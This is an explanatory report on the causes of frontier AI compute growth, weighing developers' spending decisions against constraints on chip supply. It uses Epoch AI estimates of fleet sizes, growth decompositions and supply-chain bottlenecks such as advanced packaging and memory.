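# What Drives Frontier AI Compute Growth: Developer Decisions and Chip Supply

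## Compute growth and the two explanations for it

Compute is computing power for AI. The word covers both the arithmetic that chips perform, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication), and the capacity to perform it, meaning chips in service. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use compute for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). The largest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The compute available to the leading developers has grown several-fold a year.

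That pace has two competing explanations. One is that developers and their backers chose to spend more, and suppliers made what they ordered. The other is that buyers would have bought more at almost any point, so the pace is how fast the world can make chips, memory and packaging and connect them to electricity. Both explanations fit the observed growth, but they differ on what would have made it faster or slower.

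### Three quantities under one name

"AI compute" can mean the operations in one training run, the capacity that one developer can use, or the world's whole stock of AI chips. These grow at different rates, so an argument that confuses them can reach a badly wrong conclusion.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply most of the figures below, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI gives the trend as 4 to 5 times a year and warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, which makes the recent end of the series weak.

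The usual unit for a developer's computing capacity is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and actual performance can differ.

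OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the power into chips:

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents (median estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

Over the two years, compute grew about 17-fold while power grew between nine- and tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The 2025 estimate for OpenAI has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's medians for the same date are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for xAI (now SpaceXAI). DeepMind's interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so OpenAI's lead over it is uncertain. The most recent evidence for 2026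 is about spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that compute spending grows 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter.

Final training runs use only part of a developer's compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest run without adding chips, by giving it a larger share of existing chips or running it for more weeks.

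The world stock is much larger than any one fleet. By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during the year. Growth has since eased a little. The capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also reports a doubling every nine months, but for the performance of the largest single systems. According to the headline of a November 18 data note on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year.

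When growth in the supply of new chips slows, growth in the total stock slows only gradually. If the stock was 1 unit at the end of 2024 and tripled in 2025, buyers added 2 units that year. If additions then grow 2.5-fold, buyers add 5 units in 2026, and the stock grows from 3 to 8, a factor of about 2.7. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's annual growth also approaches 2.5-fold. The absolute amounts are still large. By Epoch AI's count, the TPUs that Google's partner Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

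A developer's computing capacity equals the world stock of compute times the developer's share of it, so capacity grows by the growth factor of the stock times that of the share. If OpenAI's capacity quadruples while the world stock triples, its share must rise by a third. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 10 to 15% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and all five leading developers together probably had less than half. Much of a leading developer's recent growth could therefore come from a rising share, but growth from this source is limited. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers that start with a combined 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute each year while the stock triples would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

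### From order to use

None of these measures counts a chip when someone decides to buy it. A company such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designs the chip and sends the design to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC etches the processor dies onto silicon discs called logic wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory on one base in a step called advanced packaging, or CoWoS. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how assemblers then build the packages into accelerators and the accelerators into servers, which go into data center racks. A data center needs a building, cooling and either a grid connection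 or its own generators. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that it draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it. An engineer assigns the machine a workload only after all these steps are complete.

According to Epoch AI, logic dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about 8 weeks before. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that installation took about three months, though Epoch AI notes that the company had cut this to weeks by late 2025. With a three-month installation, the process takes about seven months from the fabrication of the dies. Yet Anthropic refers to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The rest of the wait is presumably for a place in the production queue or for a site with power.

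Timing also changes the count. Nvidia may book revenue before a cloud company receives its servers, and Epoch AI tracks chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. If chips enter service one quarter after sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use by then. With a two-quarter lag, the figure is 12 million. Deployed compute, meaning chips that are installed, powered and in use, is what matters for AI progress, but nobody observes the worldwide total directly.

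### The case for each explanation

The case that developers' decisions drive compute growth begins in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT late in 2022, users and revenue followed, and Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold within the year. Demand rose first and production quickly followed, which suggests that supply had room to grow. Developers who faced the same suppliers also made different decisions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's ferocious spending, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Most of the world's AI chips were being used by or for organizations other than the five leading developers, so a developer that wanted more could bid for them. An advocate of this explanation could also argue that today's shortages result from earlier caution, because nobody ordered enough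 packaging lines in time.

Other evidence, however, suggests that chip supply limits growth. Epoch AI notes that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, and Anthropic's filing describes a business in which "customer demand exceeds available compute". Rental prices for a GPU-hour (one hour's use of one AI chip) rose about 30% in the early months of 2026. In an informal analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the world can serve grows 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's buildout and suggests that money is not the immediate obstacle. If every buyer wants more chips than exist, one buyer's decision to spend more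 can move chips from a rival or raise their price, but it cannot increase this quarter's output. Total growth then depends on the part of the supply chain that expands most slowly.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Executives who say they want more chips rarely say at what price, and a firm about to sell shares has reason to say that its customers are queuing. Revenue figures alone are little help in choosing between the two explanations. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, up 110% in a year. We would expect growth like that if buyers chose to double their spending, but also if Nvidia sold everything it could get made.

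A third view is that the answer depends on period and place. Epoch AI takes roughly this position on period. While the leading developers hold a modest share of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow faster than the total, but once they hold most of it, total production limits their growth. Continued fourfold growth would then require annual capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centers) to more than double each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Place matters because the United States limits the sale of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer with a larger budget faces a limit on buying chips that an American one does not. According to a customs-based estimate on Epoch AI's chip page, China accounts for about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 and the United States for 72%. This third view fits the figures so far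 most easily, because OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world stock in 2025 while suppliers reported shortages.

### Why forecasters care

Suppose that growth in compute drops by half next year. The forecast for the years after that would depend heavily on the cause. If developers chose to slow down because revenue disappointed, they could change their minds and have more chips running within two or three quarters, because the factories, trained staff and power connections would still exist. If the cause was a shortage of packaging lines or memory plants, growth could not recover until more of them were built.

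The distinction between the two explanations becomes less clear over time, though. If orders fall for long enough, suppliers cancel their expansion plans, and a slowdown that began as a choice by developers then causes a real shortfall in capacity. Explaining this feedback requires stating what causes what, and when.

### A causal diagram with dates

Causes and effects can be drawn as boxes joined by arrows, with one row of boxes for each calendar quarter. Most arrows lead to a later quarter, and the rest stay within the same quarter.

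| Box | Arrows into it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | expected revenue, cost of money | short |
| Supplier investment | orders, suppliers' own view of future revenue | short |
| Production capacity | earlier supplier investment | long; a new plant takes years |
| Delivered chips | orders and capacity together | about four months |
| Powered chips | delivered chips, sites with electricity | weeks to months |
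| Capability | powered chips, algorithmic progress (better methods that need less compute) | months |
| Revenue | capability, powered chips | short |
| Expected revenue | revenue to date | short |

Powered chips bring in revenue by helping to train better models and by serving more customers with existing ones. Revenue also leads to more chips, so the diagram would look circular without its dates. The dates show that these effects happen in sequence, with revenue in 2025 shaping orders in 2026, which shape chips in 2027.

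The two explanations meet at the box for delivered chips. In the simplest version, with no prices and one kind of chip,

D(t+1) = min(O(t), K(t)),

where O stands for orders, K for production capacity and D for deliveries one period later. Take two imaginary quarters. In the tight one, buyers order 150 units and suppliers can make 100. In the slack one, buyers order 100 and suppliers can make 140. Deliveries are 100 both times, so the delivery record alone cannot separate them.

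An intervention can show whether orders or capacity limits deliveries. Intervening on a quantity means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it but every other relation stays the same. Cutting orders by a fifth lowers them to 120 in the tight quarter, where deliveries stay at 100, and to 80 in the slack quarter, where deliveries also fall to 80. Raising capacity by a fifth instead, with orders unchanged, increases deliveries to 120 in the tight quarter and has no effect on them in the slack one. Even in the tight quarter, cutting orders would have some effect eventually, because suppliers with fewer orders invest less, which leaves capacity lower some years later.

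Orders usually fall because expected revenue has fallen, and suppliers who share that expectation cut their investment too. An observer who attributes everything that follows to the drop in orders will therefore overstate the effect of cutting orders alone.

A counterfactual is the same operation applied to a past case: we keep the background conditions as they were, change one cause, and work out what would have followed. If OpenAI had ordered half as much compute in 2024, its capacity at the end of 2025 would almost certainly have been lower than 1.7 million H100-equivalents. But in a tight market, Microsoft, Meta or some smaller firm would have taken the chips, and the world total would have been nearly the same, at least until suppliers revised their plans. The choice explanation can therefore be right about a developer's compute and wrong about the world's in the same year, and much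 apparent disagreement on this subject is between people who have different totals in mind.

Exogenous causes come from outside the system under study, and endogenous causes are determined by the system itself. Which causes count as exogenous depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A university that rents a few hundred chips can treat the rental price as exogenous, since nothing it does will change the price. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do the same, since they are, according to Epoch AI, the most likely cause of the 30% rise in GPU-hour prices. In the diagram, the cost of money, a government's export rules and an earthquake in Taiwan are exogenous. Orders are endogenous, and so is production capacity over a span of years.

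### Where a developer's choice ends

"Developers chose to spend more" covers decisions by several parties. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Global Data Center Hub reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by June 30, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. Other companies carry this capacity on their balance sheets, and Anthropic's promise to pay helps them finance it. Anthropic's filing also includes plans for its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

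For now, the companies that own compute and rent it out matter a great deal. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They decide how much to build and whom to serve. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so Google DeepMind's capacity depends on how its parent divides resources. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal increased Anthropic's capacity without adding to the world's total compute.

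The cloud companies also rely on investors and lenders, whose role is growing. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that those five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, at which point they would have to draw on reserves or raise outside money. Chip designers make their own decisions too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and AMD hold inventory in anticipation of demand. This means they commit to wafers and memory before they know who will buy the finished chips.

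## Splitting growth into factors, and why the shares are not causes

Growth accounting divides the growth of a quantity among the factors that multiply together to make it. Economists use it to estimate how much of a country's growth came from more workers, more machines or better methods. It suits training compute, because the compute of a training run is a product by definition:

C = N × s × u × T,

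where N is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip, u the fraction of that speed that the run achieves on average (its utilization) and T the running time. A run on 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization for 100 days, takes about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the developer's next run uses twice as many chips for one and a half times as long. Compute triples, a rise of 200%. Chips rose by 100% and time by 50%, which leaves 50 percentage points that belong to neither factor alone. Taking logarithms removes this remainder, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs: ln 3 = ln 2 + ln 1.5, or 1.10 = 0.69 + 0.41. The extra chips account for 63% of the log growth and the extra time for 37%.

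### Epoch AI's split of training compute

Epoch AI applied this method to frontier models released since 2018. It took its database of notable models, removed those made by further training an existing model, then kept only those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, which left 63. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor except utilization, for which it had too little data.

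| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Log of growth | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 0.43 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | | 1.29 | |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 | 1.43 | |

The shares are calculated from the median growth rates and add to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI estimated the percentile ranges with a bootstrap. It resampled its models at random with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, then refitted the trends, and repeated this 500 times. The ranges show how much the growth rates depend on which models are in the sample. They don't account for errors that affect every model in the same way.

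The product of the three rates, 3.65, is about an eighth lower than the directly measured 4.17 because some data are missing. A developer may disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, so each trend comes from a different subset of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three figures for each model that had all of them and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.27, which does not differ significantly from 4.17. Rising utilization does not seem to explain the gap, since the 4.27 also leaves it out. Among the 22 models with utilization estimates, utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for about 7% of growth (90% interval 0 to 12%).

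The split is fairly robust to the choice of models and start date. Using the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10 makes no statistically significant difference, although the median share for the number of chips is 48% in the top 5 rather than 40%. Starting the data in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which would raise chip speed's share from 27% to about 33% if the other two rates stayed the same. Multiplied together, chip speed and the number of chips grow 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth Epoch AI finds in the performance of the leading AI supercomputers since 2019.

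This split helps show what would happen if one factor, most obviously training time, stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. If training time stayed constant and the other two factors kept growing at the same rate, compute would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.65-fold. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. They could build larger clusters faster or spread one run over several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

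### What the factors leave open

The largest factor, the number of chips per run, is also the hardest to interpret, because different causes can produce the same 1.69. A developer may have a bigger budget while suppliers have spare capacity. It may have wanted more chips for years and got them only when production rose. It may also have outbid another customer or moved chips from its other work.

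The number of chips a developer uses in a training run can be only loosely related to the number it has, as it was at Meta. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s, and by late that year it had built a cluster of 100,000. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 chips, twice as many as Llama 3 405B but only about a third as many as the cluster held. Chip supply probably didn't limit the run to 32,000, although other work may have filled the rest of the cluster.

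The other two factors are just as hard to attribute to developers or chip suppliers alone. Chip speed depends on the developer as well as the chip designers, because Epoch AI measures it at the number format used in training. Chips usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit raises the measured chip speed without buying anything. Chip supply can also affect training time, since a developer that can't get more chips may run the ones it has for longer. The effect of the shortage is then counted as growth in training time.

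This last possibility is the main reason not to treat the shares as causes. Suppose that, because of a shortage, chips per run had grown only 1.4-fold a year, and developers had lengthened their runs 1.85-fold a year to compensate. Training compute would have grown as fast as it did, but training time's share of that growth would have been 47% instead of 33%. Anyone who had used the original 41% share for chips per run to predict the effect of the shortage would have been wrong. A log share gives the effect of removing one factor's growth only if the other factors would still have grown at the same rate.

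The shares also depend on which factors one chooses. Compute equals spending times compute per dollar, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year while training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold. By this split, spending accounts for 78% of log growth and cheaper compute for 22%. But the money bought that much compute only because suppliers could produce it, and the split doesn't show whether they could have produced more, so the 78% doesn't establish that developers' decisions drive growth.

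### A developer's share of the world stock

The same method applies to a second identity, in which a developer's compute equals the world stock times the developer's share of it. If the developer's compute grows fourfold while the world stock triples, the increase in its share accounts for ln(4/3) / ln 4, or about 21%, of the log growth in its compute, and growth in the world stock accounts for the other 79%.

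These percentages are sensitive to modest changes in the growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic at 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so its compute grew about 5.7-fold in 2025, and share gains account for 37% of that growth. OpenAI's percentage depends on whether its compute is estimated from power capacity or from cloud bills. The two methods give similar figures for the end of 2025, but the bills imply 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, compared with roughly 385,000 in Epoch AI's power-based series. Using the bills, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, to 1.64 million. That is barely faster than the world stock grew, and share gains account for about 7% of it. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them for specific dates, whereas annual bills have to be converted into a rate at year's end. The uncertainty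 ranges overlap, but the evidence that OpenAI gained much share in 2025 is weaker than the fourfold growth in the power-based series suggests.

Measured growth also depends on the unit. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on Epoch AI's estimates, the total peak speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Their capacity to serve agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with a long context, rose 4.6-fold, mainly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips have better memory and communication between chips. A developer whose fleet is newer than average therefore has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100-equivalents.

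### How much the leading developers already use

Frontier developers can keep increasing their share of the compute stock only while other users hold a large part of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and that the frontier labs inside Google and Meta had roughly 15%. It therefore thinks the five probably used less than half.

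The medians that Epoch AI published in September add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million in service if the lag after sale is one quarter, and 51% of the 12 million in service if it is two. The 51% is slightly too high, because a longer lag also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were in operation. With those figures, the total for the five falls to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million, so their share is still less than half, but only narrowly.

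The estimate is weakest for Google and Meta, because neither discloses how much compute its frontier lab gets. The half of Google's machine-learning compute that serves its cloud business includes business customers' use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's model. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the whole, and admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. The true figure could be a third or two thirds. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that compute is split about evenly between the frontier lab and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, based partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast.

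Anthropic's figure has a different weakness because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity for investors. Scaling OpenAI's fleet by the ratio of the two companies' cloud bills would give Anthropic about 0.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.2 million. Anthropic may have grown late in the year or rented cheaper chips, so the lower number is not obviously better. Together, the five developers would have 55% of a stock of 16 million H100-equivalents if all were at the top of their 90% intervals, and 27% if all were at the bottom. Errors that large in the same direction for all five are unlikely.

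Ownership figures can't establish what drives frontier compute growth. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud and internet companies held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but they rent much of it out and use much of the rest for other products.

### Why growth by outbidding has to end

A developer that starts with a share s₀ and grows by a factor g a year, while the world stock grows by a factor w, reaches a share S after

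t = ln(S / s₀) / ln(g / w)

years. In Epoch AI's illustration of two leading developers with a combined 20%, g is 4 and w is 3, so their share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years, and passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year. With the world stock set to 100 at the start, the path looks like this:

| Year | Two developers | World stock | Share of the stock | Share of that year's new chips |
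|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% | 95% |

In year 6 the two developers would need 81,920 units out of a world stock of 72,900. The difficulty arrives earlier than their share of the stock suggests, because a developer grows mostly by buying new chips. The two would need 71% of the chips made in year 4 and nearly all of those made in year 5. Until then no other user has to give up a chip, because the stock held by everyone else grows in every year of the table, though by only about 28% in the last.

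Different assumptions change only when the share would reach 100%. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year instead of threefold, the two developers' share would double in 1.6 years and reach 100% in 3.7. If all five leading developers started at 38% and grew fourfold a year together, they would have the whole stock after about 3.3 years. Earlier forecasts, including AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, also predicted that compute use would concentrate in the leading companies. Spending so far fits that prediction. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than a twentieth of its bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

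Growth in the leading developers' share of compute would probably slow even before the share approached 100%. Epoch AI points out that long-term contracts cover much of the compute these developers don't use, so anyone else who wanted it would have to buy out the existing customer. Some customers would demand a high price, such as Meta, whose recommender systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year.

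The identity is also limited because the world stock does not grow independently of the leading developers, whose orders are one reason suppliers make more chips. By Epoch AI's medians, the five developers had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and added about 4.7 million during 2025. If the world's operational stock tripled that year to 16 million, it grew by 10.7 million, and the five took 44% of that increase.

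If the chips that developers added in 2025 had all gone to other buyers, the world stock would still have tripled. If nobody else had wanted those chips and suppliers had made fewer, the stock would have grown only about 2.1-fold. The 2025 accounts are consistent with both cases, so the 79% of a developer's growth attributed to growth in the world stock can't be read as the suppliers' part. Some of it may result from the developer's own orders.

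### When growth needs two inputs at once

The identities so far are products, so changing one factor changes the result whatever the others are. Doubling the number of chips, for example, doubles the compute of a run of any length. Much of the supply chain works differently. An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so doubling the processors without adding memory produces no extra chips. Economists call inputs that must be combined in fixed proportions perfect complements. The scarcer input determines output, just as the smaller of orders and production capacity determines deliveries.

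Suppose buyers order 120 units and suppliers can make 100, so deliveries are 100. A year later, orders and capacity are both 200, and so are deliveries. We can divide the extra 100 units between orders and capacity by raising one first and then the other. If orders rise first, deliveries stay at 100 because capacity is still 100, so we attribute all 100 extra units to capacity. If capacity rises first, deliveries rise only to 120, the number ordered, so we attribute 20 units to capacity and the other 80 to orders.

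| Which rises first | Credit to orders | Credit to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0 | 100 |
| Capacity | 80 | 20 |
| Average of the two | 40 | 60 |

Nothing in the data makes one sequence correct. For problems of this kind, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to average what each participant adds on joining across all possible sequences. Here the Shapley values are 40 for orders and 60 for capacity. Shapley values always add up to the total, interchangeable inputs have equal values, and an input that never makes a difference has a value of zero. For a product measured in logs, a factor adds the same amount in every sequence, so its Shapley value is its log share. The choice of sequence therefore made no difference in Epoch AI's split.

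Another convention is to ask how much of the rise would have disappeared without each cause. Deliveries would have reached 120 without the rise in orders, a loss of 80, and would have stayed at 100 without the rise in capacity, a loss of 100. The losses add up to 180, although deliveries rose by only 100, because the 80 new units that needed both changes are counted twice. One person can therefore be right that most of the growth depended on orders while another is right that most of it depended on capacity.

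Shapley values also have problems, because they depend on unfilled orders, which outsiders rarely observe, and on how finely we divide the inputs. Suppose orders and capacity both rise from 100 to 200 units, so deliveries do too. Orders and capacity each get half the credit. If orders had been 200 from the start, deliveries would have risen by the same amount, but capacity would get all the credit. If we instead split capacity into wafers, memory, packaging and power, each of which doubles, the credit to orders falls from a half to a fifth, even though the events are the same.

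These divisions also do not predict how the next change in orders or capacity would affect deliveries. With orders and capacity both at 200, raising only one of them would not increase deliveries, but cutting either by 20 units would reduce deliveries by 20.

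## When an input is the binding constraint

Whether more orders or more capacity would have raised deliveries depends on which limit was in force at the time. An input is a binding constraint if output would rise when more of it became available and everything else stayed the same. The earlier minimum of orders and capacity can be extended to the number of chips in service, with a separate term for each input:

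D = min(B / p, L / l, M / m, K / k, E / e).

Here B is the money that buyers will commit and p is the cost of buying and installing one chip. L is the supply of logic wafers, M of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), K of advanced packaging, and E of electrical power at finished data centers. The letters l, m, k and e are the amounts of each that one chip needs. Each fraction is the number of chips that one input would allow if the others were unlimited.

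Suppose that in some year packaging allows 100 chips, memory 110, power 125, budgets 140 and logic 200. The table relaxes these limits one after another, keeping the earlier changes in place.

| Change | Chips in service | Input that now binds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Packaging |
| Packaging rises by half, to 150 | 110 | Memory |
| Memory rises by half, to 165 | 125 | Power |
| Power doubles, to 250 | 140 | Budgets |
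| Budgets double, to 280 | 150 | Packaging again |

Raising packaging capacity by 50% increases output only from 100 chips to 110, because there is only enough memory for 110. The first 10% increase in packaging raises output by 10%, so an analyst who saw only that increase could easily forecast 150 chips for the full 50%.

The shadow price of a limit is the value of relaxing it by one unit. In the first row, the capacity to package one more chip yields one more chip. If a buyer would pay $30,000 for that chip and its inputs cost $20,000 in total, the shadow price of packaging is $10,000. The shadow price of memory is zero, because another chip's worth of memory would go unused. Memory makers still charge for what they sell, so a positive market price doesn't show that a limit binds.

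Packaging and memory can also run short at the same time. As with orders and capacity, expanding only one of them then produces no more chips. Suppliers who plan from the same forecast will often end up close to this situation, since nobody gains by building packaging lines that have no memory to package. This may be why Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components describes logic, memory and packaging as all in tight supply since 2023.

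An input that doesn't limit compute now may do so later. A teaching calculator from Stanford applies Liebig's law of the minimum to growth rates, so that compute grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. That is correct only once that input has no spare capacity. If there is enough power for 200 chips and it grows 20% a year, while there is enough packaging capacity for 100 and it grows 60% a year, packaging remains the limit for almost two and a half years. Slow growth in electricity supply therefore doesn't show that power limits compute today.

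### Four tests from growth economics

Nobody publishes the shadow price of a packaging line, and economists who advise poor countries have a similar problem. They can list dozens of things wrong with an economy but can't observe which one holds it back most. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that governments look for the constraint whose relaxation would help most and leave the others for later. In their algebra, each distortion has a multiplier, the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. The multiplier is zero where the constraint does not bind. Several multipliers can be positive at once, so their framework is more flexible than the strict minimum.

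Hausmann and colleagues compared Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved and invested little in the 1990s. Brazil paid a real overnight interest rate of over 30% in 1998, and its growth rose and fell with its access to foreign money. El Salvador paid some of the lowest rates in the region. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. They concluded that a lack of savings held back Brazil but not El Salvador.

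Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned the approach into a working method. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* explains how a United States aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, applies four tests from that paper. They carry over to chips with some adjustment:

| Test | Evidence in a poor country | Evidence in chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cost of the scarce input high? | High interest rates | High premiums, or long queues where sellers hold prices down |
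| Does output move when the input's supply moves? | Investment rises with foreign lending | Chip production rises with new packaging lines |
| Do firms pay to get around the limit? | Factories buy their own generators | Customers pay for a supplier's plant |
| Do those who need the input least do best? | Businesses that need little credit thrive | Chips that need little memory gain sales |

MCC illustrates the last test with a desert, where camels thrive and hippos don't. It calls a constraint binding only when the tests give clear and consistent evidence, and it usually identifies two or three per country. It also accepts opinion surveys as supplementary evidence, with allowance for bias. An executive's remark about shortages should also be treated as supplementary evidence that may be biased.

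### What Epoch AI's component shares measure

The best public data on these inputs come from Epoch AI, which estimated how much of the world's supply four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. On the demand side it started from its estimates of chip sales, added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and multiplied by the silicon, packaging and memory in each type of chip, with allowance for defective units. It calculated supply differently for each input:

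- For advanced logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes by the price of a wafer and scaled up for other manufacturers. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- For packaging, it drew straight lines between analysts' year-end estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.
- For memory, it used the memory maker Micron's estimates of what the whole HBM market was worth, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

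Epoch AI shifted the supply periods back to allow for manufacturing time. The four designers took more than 90% of packaging and of memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. From this, it inferred that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks for chip production in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) later lowered the packaging share to 80–85% for the period after TSMC expanded. The explorer's *Methodology* gives full-year figures of about 87% for packaging, 90% for memory and 10% for logic.

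These shares do not by themselves show that HBM or advanced packaging is the binding constraint. Epoch AI says that suppliers produce both almost exclusively for AI, so AI chip designers would take most of the output even if supply were plentiful. Similarly, aircraft burn nearly all of the world's jet fuel during both gluts and shortages, because hardly anyone else wants it.

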